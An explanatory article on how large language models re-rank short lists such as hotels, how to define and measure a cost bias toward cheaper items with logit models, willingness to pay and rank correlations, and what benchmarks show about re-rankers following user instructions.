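# Cost bias and instruction-following failures in language models that re-rank options

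## How a language model re-ranks a list, and how a user tells it what to prefer

A re-ranker is a model that reorders a short list found by an earlier search step. Search engines and online shops have used small, purpose-built re-rankers for years. More recently, researchers and companies have used large language models for this, the general-purpose text systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Users can tell these models what they prefer in an ordinary sentence ("somewhere quiet, I don't mind paying for it"), where older systems needed filter menus.

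That advantage shrinks if the model has a cost bias, meaning that it favors cheaper items even after accounting for the user's instruction and the items' other attributes. Some language models weigh price heavily and others hardly respond to it, so a general cost bias is still a hypothesis. Testing it requires knowing what input a re-ranker receives and which order would have been right.

### The two-stage pipeline

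Language models are too slow and expensive to read a whole catalogue. *Rank-without-GPT* (Zhang, Hofstätter and colleagues) describes the standard design, in which a fast search program called a retriever first cuts a collection of up to billions of documents down to a few candidates, and the re-ranker then orders only those. In an early test of the idea for recommendations, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave language models lists of 20 films or video games to order (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems*).

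*LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (Ntimane, Cunha and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial re-ranking system run by QuintoAndar, a Latin American housing marketplace. A customer types a request into a chat assistant. One language model converts the request into search filters such as location, price range and number of bedrooms, and the company's existing search engine fetches matching properties. Another language model call then scores each property against the full request, and the customer sees the top five. In a month-long randomised trial in 2026, re-ranking raised clicks by 5.3% and scheduled visits by 4.8%, but added 4.2 seconds to each response.

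A re-ranker can only promote options that the retriever found and passed on to it. In *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026), the retriever returned 100 candidates, but the language models that ordered whole lists received only the top 30, and the other 70 stayed below them in their original order. If the retriever returns mostly budget hotels, a budget hotel at the top is not evidence that the re-ranker prefers low prices. Similarly, if a filter has already removed everything above the customer's price limit, as can happen at QuintoAndar, the re-ranker cannot break that limit. A fair test therefore fixes the candidates in advance. In *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking*, Lyu and Xia (2026) gave every re-ranker identical lists of 20 to 200 products, with each list containing the item the user went on to review.

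### Three ways to ask for an order

Suppose a search step has returned these five invented hotels, in this order:

| No. | Hotel | Price per night | Stars | Review score | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cedar | $185 | 4 | 8.1 | 0.6 km |
| 2 | Elm | $320 | 5 | 9.0 | 0.3 km |
| 3 | Alder | $95 | 2 | 7.4 | 3.5 km |
| 4 | Dogwood | $240 | 4 | 9.3 | 1.2 km |
| 5 | Birch | $140 | 3 | 8.8 | 2.0 km |

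**Pointwise** re-ranking judges each hotel alone. A prompt might read: "The user wants a well-reviewed hotel. Birch: $140, 3 stars, 8.8/10, 2.0 km out. Good match? Reply 1 for yes, 0 for no." The software around the model does not have to rely on the digit that comes back. Lyu and Xia read off the model's internal scores for the two possible answers, z₁ and z₀, and converted them into a probability:

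s = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

Sorting the hotels by s gives the ranking. QuintoAndar's system is also pointwise, but it prompts the model directly for a score between 0 and 1.

Scores from separate calls have to be comparable, so a 0.8 for Birch must mean the same as a 0.8 for Elm. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) argues that such calibration is very hard and unnecessary, since a ranking needs only relative order. Price makes the problem worse because nothing on Birch's card shows whether $140 is cheap for that city on that night. To address this, Ntimane and colleagues added summary figures for the whole candidate list, including its price range and median values, to every prompt, which improved their measure of ranking quality by a modest 0.8%.

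**Pairwise** re-ranking compares two hotels at a time: "Which suits this user better? A: Birch, $140, 8.8/10. B: Dogwood, $240, 9.3/10. Reply A or B." In the simplest scheme in *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025), a hotel earns one point for each win and half a point for each tie, and the hotels are ranked by total points. Five hotels make only 10 pairs, but twenty make 190, and Ntimane and colleagues rejected the method for that reason. A sorting algorithm needs fewer comparisons, but it assumes that a model that picks Dogwood over Birch and Birch over Alder will also pick Dogwood over Alder, which is not always true of language models.

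**Listwise** re-ranking puts all the candidates into one prompt, such as "Here are five hotels, numbered 1 to 5. Order them for a user who wants the best reviews. Reply with numbers only." The model returns a line of text such as [4] > [2] > [5] > [1] > [3]. One call ranks the whole list, and the model can compare prices and reviews across all the candidates.

A model that outputs a whole list, rather than a single digit, may drop a hotel or add one that was never on the list. Hou and colleagues found invented items in about 3% of GPT-3.5's answers. Abdallah and colleagues also rate listwise methods as the most sensitive to input order, a weakness called position bias. When a list is too long to fit in a prompt, developers slide a window from the bottom to the top, re-ordering one stretch at a time and carrying the best items upward.

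Newer listwise systems may write out their reasoning before giving the order. *Re$^3$Rank* (2026) describes others that skip the written answer and extract relevance from the model's attention patterns, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the text influences another.

### Four ways to state a preference

A **hard constraint** is an instruction that an item either meets or fails, such as "under $200". A **single objective** is an instruction to maximize or minimize one quantity, such as "cheapest" or "best reviewed, price does not matter". A **soft preference** is an instruction to weigh one attribute more than another, such as "reviews matter more than price". If the user gives no instruction about the trade-off, the model has to infer it from a **description of the user**.

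These differ in how much of the correct order they settle. For the five hotels:

| Instruction | Correct order |
|---|---|
| "Cheapest" | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood, Elm |
| "Best reviewed, price does not matter" | Dogwood, Elm, Birch, Cedar, Alder |
| "Under $200" | Alder, Birch and Cedar in any order; then Dogwood and Elm in any order |

A single objective determines the whole ranking, except for ties. The "cheapest" and "best reviewed" orders disagree on eight of the ten possible pairs of hotels, so a model that favored price when told to rank by reviews would be easy to detect. Even ranking Birch above Dogwood would be an error, because Birch is $100 cheaper but has the lower review score.

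"Under $200" determines much less of the order. Five hotels can be ranked in 120 ways, and 12 of them satisfy the cap. A model that answers Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood, Elm has followed the instruction, but it may also have sorted by price, which nobody asked for. We can't tell from the answer alone whether it did.

*SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 600 shopping requests. To score lists where a user has given both hard constraints and soft preferences, it puts every item that meets all the constraints above every item that fails one. Within each group, it orders items by a utility score, which rises with the share of constraints met and the weighted sum of the soft preferences, and falls for problems such as missing or conflicting evidence. For the request "under $200, best reviewed first", this rule gives the order Birch, Cedar, Alder, Dogwood, Elm. Dogwood has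 the best reviews but comes fourth because it doesn't meet the price limit.

Real users are less strict than the *SafeGEO* rule. *U-Define* (2026), a study of planning software, defines hard constraints as rules that must never be violated, but notes that people struggle to decide how strict a given rule should be. QuintoAndar's customers sometimes accept a price above their budget for a particular amenity. Ntimane and colleagues had a language model judge their rankings and allowed it to prefer properties that slightly broke a limit but offered much better value overall. By that standard, a $205 hotel near the top of an "under $200" list might be good service, though it is a mistake under the *SafeGEO* rule.

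Soft preferences leave the most room for argument, and a little arithmetic shows why. Rescale price and review score so that the best of the five hotels gets 1 and the worst gets 0 on each. Birch then scores 0.80 on price and 0.74 on reviews, while Dogwood scores 0.36 and 1.00. A user who says "reviews matter more than price" might mean a weight of 0.6 on reviews and 0.4 on price:

- Birch: 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.76
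- Dogwood: 0.6 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.74

Birch wins, but with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, Dogwood wins by 0.81 to 0.76. Both weightings are consistent with the user's instruction. So if a model ranks a cheaper hotel first after a user states a soft preference for quality, that does not by itself show cost bias. To show it, an experimenter needs either many lists or an instruction to ignore price.

When a model works from a description of the user, even the weights are guesswork. Hou and colleagues listed the films a person had watched. *MemRerank* (2026) gives a product re-ranker a short written memory of the user's preferences. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) describes travellers, such as a family on a budget or a couple who care about the environment. "Budget family" suggests fairly clearly that the user wants low prices. A job title or a bank's email may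 also hint at what the user prefers, but the user may not want a model to act on it.

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) combined nearly all of these in an experiment on 13 models choosing among flights, health insurance plans and doctoral programmes. Each catalogue held 200 options, and the model returned five recommendations. The request was neutral, asked for something cheap, asked for quality, or set a price cap that the cheapest quarter of the catalogue would meet. The researchers separately varied what the model could learn about the user, from nothing at all to a full profile or an email inbox. They could therefore compare what a user asks for with what a model infers, on the same items at the same prices.

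The type of re-ranker also limits which instructions it can follow. A pointwise model sees one hotel's card at a time, so it can check "under $200" but not "cheapest", which depends on the other four hotels' prices. If it fails at "cheapest", the cause may be this missing information rather than a preference about price.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and prompting

Pre-training is the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Travel reviews and bargain-hunting advice in that text could influence how the model treats prices before anyone asks it to rank hotels.

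Fine-tuning adjusts a model's internal numerical settings by training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as lists already in a good order. Zhang and colleagues used it because the open models they worked with often returned malformed lists without it. They found that training on 5,000 well-ordered lists was 97% as effective as training on 10,000.

Prompting changes only the text the model receives during use and leaves those settings unchanged. Examples include adding "ignore price" to a request and rewriting the request to put the user's main wish first.

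### Ranking a list and picking one item

Much of the evidence on how language models treat price comes from a related task, in which the model picks one item to buy or book. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models sets of two or three New York hotels and told them to book one by replying with a single letter. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where a model looks at eight products and puts one in the basket. Baig and colleagues had models recommend one of five invented hotels. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses 240 dilemmas between hotel rooms that differ in features and price.

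A pick gives less information than a ranking. If a model picks Dogwood from the five hotels, we learn that it prefers Dogwood to each of the other four, which settles four of the ten pairs. A model could put the best-reviewed hotel first and then order the other four by price, and an experiment that asks only for a pick would not reveal the ordering by price.

The prompts also differ. Allouah and colleagues' default prompt told the model that the shopper had no particular requirements and left it to judge what would suit a typical person. That works well for testing what a model does by default, but a re-ranker usually has a request to follow. Errors also have different consequences, because a bad pick gets bought, whereas a user can still scroll down a badly ordered list. This difference is smaller when an assistant shows only its top few results.

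Picking one option and ranking a list are closely related tasks, and some re-rankers build their rankings from picks. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) describes Setwise, in which the model repeatedly picks the most relevant item from a small group and a sorting algorithm combines the picks into an order. Lyu and Xia used a single question instead. They asked the open model Qwen2.5 which product the user would choose next, then sorted all the products by the probability the model gave to each one's label. This assumes that the product with the second-highest probability of being picked first is also the one the model would rank second, which is plausible but needs checking.

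In Kireyev's study, a model's choices between pairs of hotels partly predicted its choices from longer lists. Preferences estimated from the pairs predicted the model's pick from five hotels 42–52% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and the pick was among the two predicted favourites 66–84% of the time. These results cover only the model's first choice, so they don't show whether the preferences also predict the lower places in a ranking.

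*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) studied whole rankings directly by examining how three commercial models ordered sets of ten skincare products. Ratings, prices and review counts together explained 82.4% of the variation in rank, compared with 6.5% for position in the list and 1.2% for brand. The models in this experiment therefore ranked mostly on the listed facts. But the 82.4% combines price with signs of quality, so it doesn't show how much of the order came from a preference for cheaper products.

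## What counts as a cost bias, and how it is measured

To distinguish a preference for low prices from a response to quality, researchers need an exact definition of cost bias and a way to measure the effect of price alone.

### The definition

A re-ranker has a cost bias when a lower price moves an item further up the list than the user's instruction justifies, after allowing for the item's other attributes. The same ranking can therefore be biased under one user's instruction and correct under another's.

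| What the user said | How much price should count | What would show a cost bias |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheapest" | It decides the whole order | Nothing could |
| Nothing about price | Open | Nothing could; any pull is a default price lean |
| "Reviews matter more than price" | Less than reviews | Price outweighs reviews across many lists |
| "Best reviewed, price does not matter" | Only in ties | Cheaper hotels beat better-reviewed ones more often than chance errors would explain |

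When the user has said nothing about price, some preference for cheaper items is a reasonable default, because most people would rather pay less for the same room. A very strong preference may serve some users badly, but it doesn't break any instruction.

Ranking cheap items higher can also be the correct response to a request. An experimenter who overlooks a line in the prompt about a student on a tight budget will mistake an appropriate ranking for bias.

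Random error is harder to rule out. Suppose a user wants the hotel with the best reviews, and that hotel is also the most expensive on the list. Any wrong first choice will then be cheaper, even if the model picks at random. An experiment that used only such lists would make every imperfect model appear to have a cost bias. The experimenter also needs lists in which the best-reviewed hotel is cheap, so that random errors can favor more expensive hotels too.

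### Hard cases

A user might ask for the hotels with the best reviews and add that price does not matter. If two hotels both score 9.0, one at $140 and one at $240, a language model that puts the $140 hotel first has still followed the instruction, because the instruction does not specify how to order ties. But a statistical model fitted to many such lists would show an effect of price on the ranking. Experimenters should therefore remove ties on the attribute the user named before they look for bias, or analyze them separately.

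A cost bias is milder when the options nearly tie on quality. Among the five invented hotels, Birch costs $140 and scores 8.8, while Elm costs $320 and scores 9.0. A model that ranks Birch first gives up 0.2 review points to save $180, even though the user said not to count cost. This still meets the definition of a cost bias, but many users would forgive it.

The average price of the top-ranked hotel is a poor measure of whether a model followed a request for quality, because the better hotel is sometimes the cheaper one. Dogwood costs $80 less than Elm and has better reviews, so a model that puts Elm first for a user who wants the best reviews has erred toward the expensive option rather than the cheap one. If the user cares about hotel stars instead, Elm is the right choice.

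Models sometimes confuse a preference for comfort with a preference for higher prices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, one prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying and who wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. It also included three past choices of the more expensive room. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro then favored higher prices for their own sake, even though the prompt listed each room's view, floor and other features. "Premium" is more ambiguous than "comfortable" because some people use it to mean expensive, so an experimenter who uses the word should say beforehand which attributes it covers.

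### The logit choice model

Economists infer preferences from choices with the logit model, which Kireyev applied to hotel bookings. It assigns each option a utility, V, which is a weighted sum of the option's attributes. With only a price p and a review score r, that is:

V = β × ln(p) + γ × r

Here β is the price weight, which is negative if higher prices put the model off, and γ is the review weight. The probability of picking hotel A over hotel B depends only on the difference in their utilities:

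P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. For longer lists, each hotel's probability is exp(V) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all hotels. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded picks most probable.

Both hotel studies ran their main experiments at temperature zero, which removes nearly all randomness from a language model's answers, so it may seem odd to describe its choices with probabilities. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* interprets the randomness in these probabilities as variation between tasks that the listed attributes don't capture. On this reading, a 70% probability of choosing A means the model would pick A in about seven of ten different tasks with the same utility difference.

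**Position.** Kireyev's equation includes a constant for any tendency to pick the first option, and each language model received every task twice, with the order of the hotels swapped. Suppose A's utility is 0.2 higher than B's and being listed first adds 0.5 to an option's utility. A's advantage is then 0.7 when it comes first and −0.3 when it comes second, and the average is the true 0.2. The effect of position can be large. For Llama 3.3 70B, *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* estimated a constant of −1.98 against the second option, and −1.93 with the order swapped. Based on the model's price weight, first place was worth about HK$960, on rooms costing HK$1,600 to HK$3,200.

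Swapping the order of the hotels doesn't fix the measurement if a model ignores the hotels altogether. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) warn in *A Cue's Hidden Price* that a model that always takes the first option picks each hotel half the time, which looks like indifference. Its price weight will be close to zero, which looks like perfect obedience when the instruction is "price does not matter". Researchers can catch this by checking the weight on whatever the user did ask for. If that is also near zero, the model was not following the instruction.

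A price term of the form β × ln(p) makes equal percentage changes in price count equally. With a price weight of −1, going from $100 to $200 lowers utility by 0.69, while going from $500 to $600 lowers it by only 0.18. A linear term, β × p, would treat both $100 steps alike. Among the 21 models in Kireyev's study that clearly booked less at higher prices, the linear form fit better for ten, the logarithmic form fit better for ten, and one was a tie. Kireyev also sorted prices into ten bands and gave each band its own weight. This showed that GPT-5.4 Nano slightly preferred the second-cheapest band to the cheapest, which a single price weight can't capture.

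**Other attributes.** Better hotels usually charge more, so price has to vary independently of quality for the equation to separate their effects. Kireyev drew a new price from each hotel's real range every time the hotel appeared. Leaving an attribute out of the equation can still distort the other weights, including the one on price. Adding neighborhoods cut GPT-5.4's apparent preference for the Wyndham chain from 2.17 to 1.23.

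### A worked example

Task 113 in PriceBench, Kireyev's set of hotel choices, offers these two options:

| | A: voco Times Square South | B: Kimpton Theta New York |
|---|---|---|
| Price per night | $148 | $281 |
| Review score | 8.0 (1,406 reviews) | 8.2 (697 reviews) |
| Stars | 3 | 4 |
| Neighborhood | Hell's Kitchen | Times Square |

Both rooms have a king bed and free cancellation, and neither includes breakfast. The prompt states no preference. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 books A, while Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, books B.

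GPT-5.4 has a price weight of −7.02 and a review weight of about 3.00, a figure that follows from its published willingness to pay. Phi-4 Mini's weights are −0.76 and 3.26. The difference in log price is ln(281) − ln(148) = 0.641, and the difference in review score is 0.2. B's utility minus A's is therefore:

- GPT-5.4: (−7.02 × 0.641) + (3.00 × 0.2) = −4.50 + 0.60 = −3.90, which gives B a 2% chance
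- Phi-4 Mini: (−0.76 × 0.641) + (3.26 × 0.2) = −0.49 + 0.65 = +0.16, which gives B a 54% chance

The two models give reviews almost the same weight, so their disagreement comes from price. If GPT-5.4 used Phi-4 Mini's review weight, it would still have a 98% chance of booking A.

This calculation leaves out stars, neighborhood and the number of reviews. Stars would help B, but not enough to change GPT-5.4's choice. Kireyev found the two highest star weights in Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.50) and Gemma3 27B (1.18), so B's extra star could add at most 1.18 for GPT-5.4 or Phi-4 Mini. Adding 1.18 would raise B's chance to 6% with GPT-5.4 and to 79% with Phi-4 Mini.

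GPT-5.4's choice is not evidence of a cost bias, because nobody told it how to treat price. If the user had asked for the best-reviewed hotel and said that price did not matter, booking A would have been an error.

### Willingness to pay

Utility has no natural unit, but dividing one weight by another turns it into money. Suppose a hotel's review score rises by a small amount dr, and its price rises by just enough, dp, to leave its utility unchanged:

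β × dp/p + γ × dr = 0

Rearranging gives the willingness to pay for one more review point:

dp/dr = (γ / |β|) × p

NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling* describes willingness to pay as generally a ratio of coefficients. Because price enters the model as a logarithm, willingness to pay depends on the price level, so Kireyev evaluates it at $250 a night. GPT-5.4's willingness to pay is 3.00 / 7.02 × $250 = $107 per review point, and Phi-4 Mini's is about $1,070.

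The same weights give the price of B at which each model would be indifferent between the hotels in task 113. Given B's extra 0.2 review points, GPT-5.4 would choose B at any price below $161, and Phi-4 Mini at any price below $349. B costs $281, so Phi-4 Mini chooses it and GPT-5.4 does not.

Very large values of willingness to pay should not be taken literally. The $1,070 is a rate of exchange for small changes around $250. Taken at face value, Phi-4 Mini's weights imply that one full review point would justify adding about $18,000 to a $250 room, which means that price barely affects the model's choices. The estimates also depend on the form of the price term. In Kireyev's study, the highest willingness to pay is about 16 times the lowest with log prices and 31 times with linear prices, although the order of the models hardly changes.

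Buecheler and colleagues measure the effect of sales cues without choosing a price curve. They show a model two matched products, one of which carries a sales line such as "Recommended by audio experts", and raise that product's price in steps until the model picks it only half the time. For six of their sales lines and similar cues, the model chose the promoted product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, yet the price increases needed to cancel the cues ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Counting how often a model picks the cheaper hotel can also hide differences in the strength of a bias, since two models that both do so 98% of the time may differ greatly in how much quality they would give up to save money.

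### Why raw price weights mislead

A model's price weight depends both on how strongly it prefers cheaper hotels and on its decisiveness, which is how consistently its choices follow the hotels' attributes. GPT-5.4's price weight is nine times Phi-4 Mini's, but that doesn't by itself mean GPT-5.4 has the stronger preference for cheaper hotels.

Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* gives the full logit formula, which multiplies utility by a scale factor, μ. All options are about equally likely to be chosen when μ is close to zero, while the option with the highest utility is almost always chosen when μ is very large. Choices reveal only the products μβ and μγ, so a fitted price weight of −4 could come from a large underlying price weight in a model that chooses erratically or a smaller one in a model that chooses consistently.

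For example, Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, trades money for reviews at about the same rate as GPT-5.4, but less consistently. Kireyev estimates its willingness to pay for a review point at $127, close to GPT-5.4's $107, and the margins of error overlap. Its estimated price weight is −1.59, less than a quarter the size of GPT-5.4's, but this difference reflects less consistent choices rather than a lower priority on price relative to reviews.

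Willingness to pay avoids this problem because it is one weight divided by the other, which cancels μ. A difference in decisiveness alone also can't explain the disagreement between GPT-5.4 and Phi-4 Mini, because a different μ would have changed their review weights and price weights by the same factor.

If a language model puts small weights on both price and reviews, its choices may look random but depend on something the researcher didn't measure, such as the hotels' names. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain that people's weights look small when factors outside the equation drive their choices. They also show that no standard statistical model can separate this effect from other reasons why weights rise and fall together.

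### Comparing price weights across instructions

To test for a cost bias, a researcher needs to show a model the same lists under at least three prompts, fit the weights separately for each, and compare them:

- **No instruction about price.** The price weight is the model's default price lean.
- **"Price does not matter."** The weight that remains is the residual price weight. With ties removed, it should be zero, and a clearly negative value is a cost bias.
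- **"Prefer premium."** Price should count for less, relative to the attributes that "premium" covers, than it does by default. A positive price weight suggests that the model has read "premium" as "expensive".

Even a small residual price weight can decide a booking. Suppose that in task 113 a user tells GPT-5.4 that price does not matter, and its review weight stays at 3.00. Again leaving stars aside, the cheaper hotel would still be the more likely choice if the price weight were more negative than −0.94. GPT-5.4 could therefore lose 86% of its default price weight and still wrongly favor the cheaper hotel.

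People also give some weight to things they say they ignore. Hess (2014), in *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys*, had 916 rail travellers choose between tickets and then asked whether they had ignored wifi, seat reservations or ticket flexibility. Those who said they had ignored wifi still chose as if it were worth £1.00, compared with £5.02 for everyone else. The comparison with a re-ranker is imperfect because the travellers were describing their own past choices, whereas a re-ranker is given an instruction, and because Hess did not ask whether they had ignored the fare.

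The comparison between prompts has to allow for decisiveness, because a new instruction can make a model more erratic. Kireyev refitted the weights of six models after changing the prompt. One version said that the model was booking for a value-conscious client, and another presented the hotels as JSON, a structured data format. Two of the results show the problem:

| Model and prompt | Price weight | Review weight | Price weight ÷ review weight |
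|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B, standard | −5.56 | 1.56 | −3.6 |
| Gemma2 9B, value-conscious client | −2.01 | 1.73 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, standard | −1.56 | 0.80 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, JSON | −0.39 | 0.32 | −1.2 |

Gemma2's price weight fell by 64% while its review weight rose slightly, so its trade-off between the two changed. Surprisingly, the words "value-conscious" made price count for less. Qwen3's price weight fell by 75%, but its review weight also fell by 60%, and the attributes explained almost none of its choices under JSON. Its willingness to pay was $203 with a standard error of $84, too imprecise to distinguish from the $128 under the standard prompt. If the new prompt had also said "price does not matter", a researcher looking only at price weights would have concluded that Qwen3 followed the instruction better than Gemma2.

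For this test, the ratio in the last column works better than its inverse, willingness to pay. When a model ignores price, calculating willingness to pay means dividing by almost zero. Kireyev could not give a dollar figure for Phi-4 Mini under JSON, for example, because its price weight was +0.03 with a standard error of 0.14. The ratio in the last column is close to zero in such cases, which correctly indicates that the model ignores price.

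Perfect instruction-following also makes weights hard to measure. If a language model always picks the best-reviewed hotel, as instructed, the review weight has no finite estimate. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Gemini-3.1-Pro always took the cheapest room for a budget-minded student, and the logit model could not be fitted. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B took the cheapest room more than 95% of the time. Their weights could be estimated, but some made little sense, including one that implied a dislike of harbor views.

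In such cases, counting violations is simpler and more reliable. The researcher can also borrow the price steps from Buecheler and colleagues, telling the model that price does not matter and then repeatedly raising the price of the better-reviewed hotel. A model that follows the instruction should never switch away from that hotel. However, price may also signal quality, a possibility that Buecheler and colleagues say their design does not rule out. If a model infers quality from price, that inference could partly hide a bias toward cheap hotels.

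The hotel descriptions must stay identical across the three prompts. When the hotel-view study shortened its description of club access, Llama 3.3 70B's willingness to pay for that access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. A drop like that could easily be mistaken for an effect of the instruction.

### Measuring cost bias in a full ranking

The logit model extends to whole rankings by treating each one as a series of picks. For the order Dogwood, Elm, Birch, Cedar, Alder, the language model picks Dogwood from five hotels, then Elm from the remaining four, and so on. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of those picks. This method uses the full ranking, but it assumes the weights are the same for every pick. Researchers should therefore also fit the upper and lower places separately, in case price has more weight in the lower ones.

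A rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two orderings agree, is easier to compute. However, the plain correlation between price and position is misleading. Suppose a user asks for the best reviews and says that price does not matter, and the model returns Birch, Dogwood, Elm, Cedar, Alder. This order wrongly puts Birch ahead of two more expensive hotels with better reviews. Yet its correlation with an order from cheapest to most expensive is −0.3, which seems to show a preference for expensive hotels. The correlation is negative because the expensive hotels on this list mostly have better reviews.

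A partial correlation holds the reviews fixed. Let a be the correlation between the model's order and the cheapest-first order, b the correlation between the cheapest-first and best-reviewed orders, and c the correlation between the model's order and the best-reviewed order:

partial correlation = (a − b × c) / √((1 − b²) × (1 − c²))

Here a = −0.3, b = −0.8 and c = 0.7, so the result is 0.26 / 0.43 = +0.61. The positive sign means that the model ranks cheaper hotels higher than their reviews justify. One list of five hotels is too little evidence to establish a bias, so a real test would average over many lists and control for stars and distance. The formula is undefined for a model that ranks perfectly by reviews, because c is then 1 and the denominator is zero.

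Counting pairs avoids that failure and helps separate bias from noise. In eight of the ten pairs, the cheaper hotel has worse reviews, so the cheapest-first and best-reviewed orders disagree. In the other two (Birch and Cedar, Dogwood and Elm), the cheaper hotel has better reviews. A model with a cost bias should make more mistakes in the first group, while a merely careless model should make them in both. The ranking above gets two of the eight pairs wrong and both of the others right. The comparison is fair only if the gaps in review score are similar in both groups, since models make more errors when the scores are close.

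Position bias can also create a false link between rank and price. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, found that rearranging the same candidates can change a model's scores, pairwise preferences and final ranking. If a search engine lists hotels cheapest first and the re-ranker tends to keep the order it receives, its rankings will correlate with price even if it gives price no weight. Researchers therefore need to shuffle each list several times and measure the correlation across all the resulting rankings. Bito and colleagues add that a model can still give inconsistent rankings even when each input position reaches the top equally often.

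## Do re-rankers follow instructions at all?

A re-ranker that puts a cheap hotel first after the user has said that price does not matter may have a cost bias, may have missed the instruction, or may favor whatever comes first in the list. One way to tell these apart is to give the same model a control instruction unrelated to money, such as "closest to the centre", on lists where distance and price are unrelated. A model that also fails this test has a problem that is not limited to cost. Researchers have run many tests of instruction-following in ranking, though few involve shopping.

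### Instructions that change what counts as relevant

Many of these tests build on *FollowIR* (2024), which reused instructions written for people. The Text Retrieval Conference, a series of shared search evaluations, gives its professional assessors a detailed note on what makes a document relevant to each query. *FollowIR* pairs each note with a changed version that should produce a different ranking. *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026) lists 152 such queries from three collections.

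A model that ignores the change returns the same list twice. FollowIR's score, p-MRR, measures how far the list moves, and in which direction. Take a document that is relevant under one instruction but not under the other. Let R₁ be its rank under the instruction that makes it relevant, and R₂ its rank under the other:

- if R₁ is the better (smaller) rank, the score is 1 − R₁/R₂
- if R₂ is the better rank, the score is R₂/R₁ − 1

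A document that falls from second to eighth when it becomes irrelevant scores 1 − 2/8 = +0.75. If it rises from eighth to second instead, it scores −0.75, and if its rank doesn't change, it scores 0. Because the score uses ratios of ranks, a move from 100th to 50th counts as much as a move from second to first. Researchers average the scores and usually multiply the average by 100.

In *Can Instructed Retrieval Models Really Support Exploration?*, Maheshwari, Mysore and Zamani (2026) applied this score to a search for scientific papers. The model received one paper's abstract and had to rank 200 other papers by how similar they were in background, method or results. Rankings based on the experts' judgments scored +25.3. Llama-3-70B scored +4.4, GPT-4o about +1, and Llama-3-8B −4.0, which means its lists moved the wrong way on average.

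GPT-4o was still much better than Llama-3-70B at putting relevant papers near the top, with a ranking-quality score of 41.1 against 34.8. Maheshwari and colleagues tested GritLM-7B, a model trained to follow search instructions, with a generic instruction in place of the specific one. The model's p-MRR fell from 2.0 to 0.2, but its ranking quality hardly changed (42.4 to 42.1). A good score on an ordinary ranking test is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow a user's instructions about price.

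*Beyond Content Relevance* (2024) introduces InfoSearch, a benchmark whose instructions are closer to a shopper's request because they concern properties of the documents, such as being written for beginners, being in Chinese or coming from an official source. Each of the 600 core queries has a plain version, versions that add a condition, and versions that add the opposite condition. The main score, WISE, rises when documents that meet the condition move up the ranking under that condition and down under the opposite one, and it gives more weight to changes near the top.

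In *Every Clause Counts*, Ahmed and Al Musaddiq (2026) compared published InfoSearch results with those of their own system, DMReranker. DMReranker splits the instruction into clauses, has a small model answer one question per clause, and multiplies the resulting probabilities. The table below also includes RankZephyr, an open model trained to order lists.

| Condition | GPT-4o | RankZephyr | DMReranker |
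|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 63.0 | 53.9 | 58.3 |
| Language | 53.1 | 10.6 | 46.7 |
| Source | 45.2 | −0.3 | 65.2 |
| Format | 21.9 | 7.8 | 45.3 |
| Length | 10.2 | 7.8 | 37.9 |
| Audience | 7.4 | 7.4 | 52.1 |
| **Average** | **33.5** | **14.5** | **50.9** |

GPT-4o did well on conditions it could check by reading the text, such as a required keyword, and badly on conditions that require judging the whole document, such as its intended audience. If the same holds for ranking hotels, "under $200" should be easy to follow, because the price is printed on the card, while "good for a quiet weekend" should be hard. A model could then look biased toward price because it follows price instructions better than vague requests for quality. The fairest way to test for cost bias is to ask for an attribute as easy to read as the price, such as the review score.

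Some re-rankers in the InfoSearch comparison scored below zero, including RankVicuna at −6.5. A slightly negative score is about what a model gets for ignoring the instruction, so these scores don't necessarily mean that the re-rankers did the opposite of what the user wanted. When Ahmed and Al Musaddiq removed every condition from their own system and let it rank by topic alone, it averaged −4.0.

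The form of the question also matters. The same small model got a WISE score of 32.9 when asked one combined question about topic and conditions, and 47.6 when asked separate questions. So part of the failure comes from how the software presents the instruction, rather than from what the model is able to judge.

InfoSearch's second, stricter score counts an instruction as followed only if the right document gains under the instruction and loses under its reverse. GPT-4o met this standard 32% of the time and DMReranker 19%, but DMReranker's figure rises to 67% when Ahmed and Al Musaddiq calculate it from ranks instead of raw scores. DMReranker multiplies a document's score by a number no greater than 1 for each extra clause, so even a document that meets the condition perfectly cannot gain in raw score. Raw scores can also mislead anyone who tests a pointwise re-ranker on price, because a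 hotel whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.7 after the user adds "price does not matter" may still have risen in the ranking.

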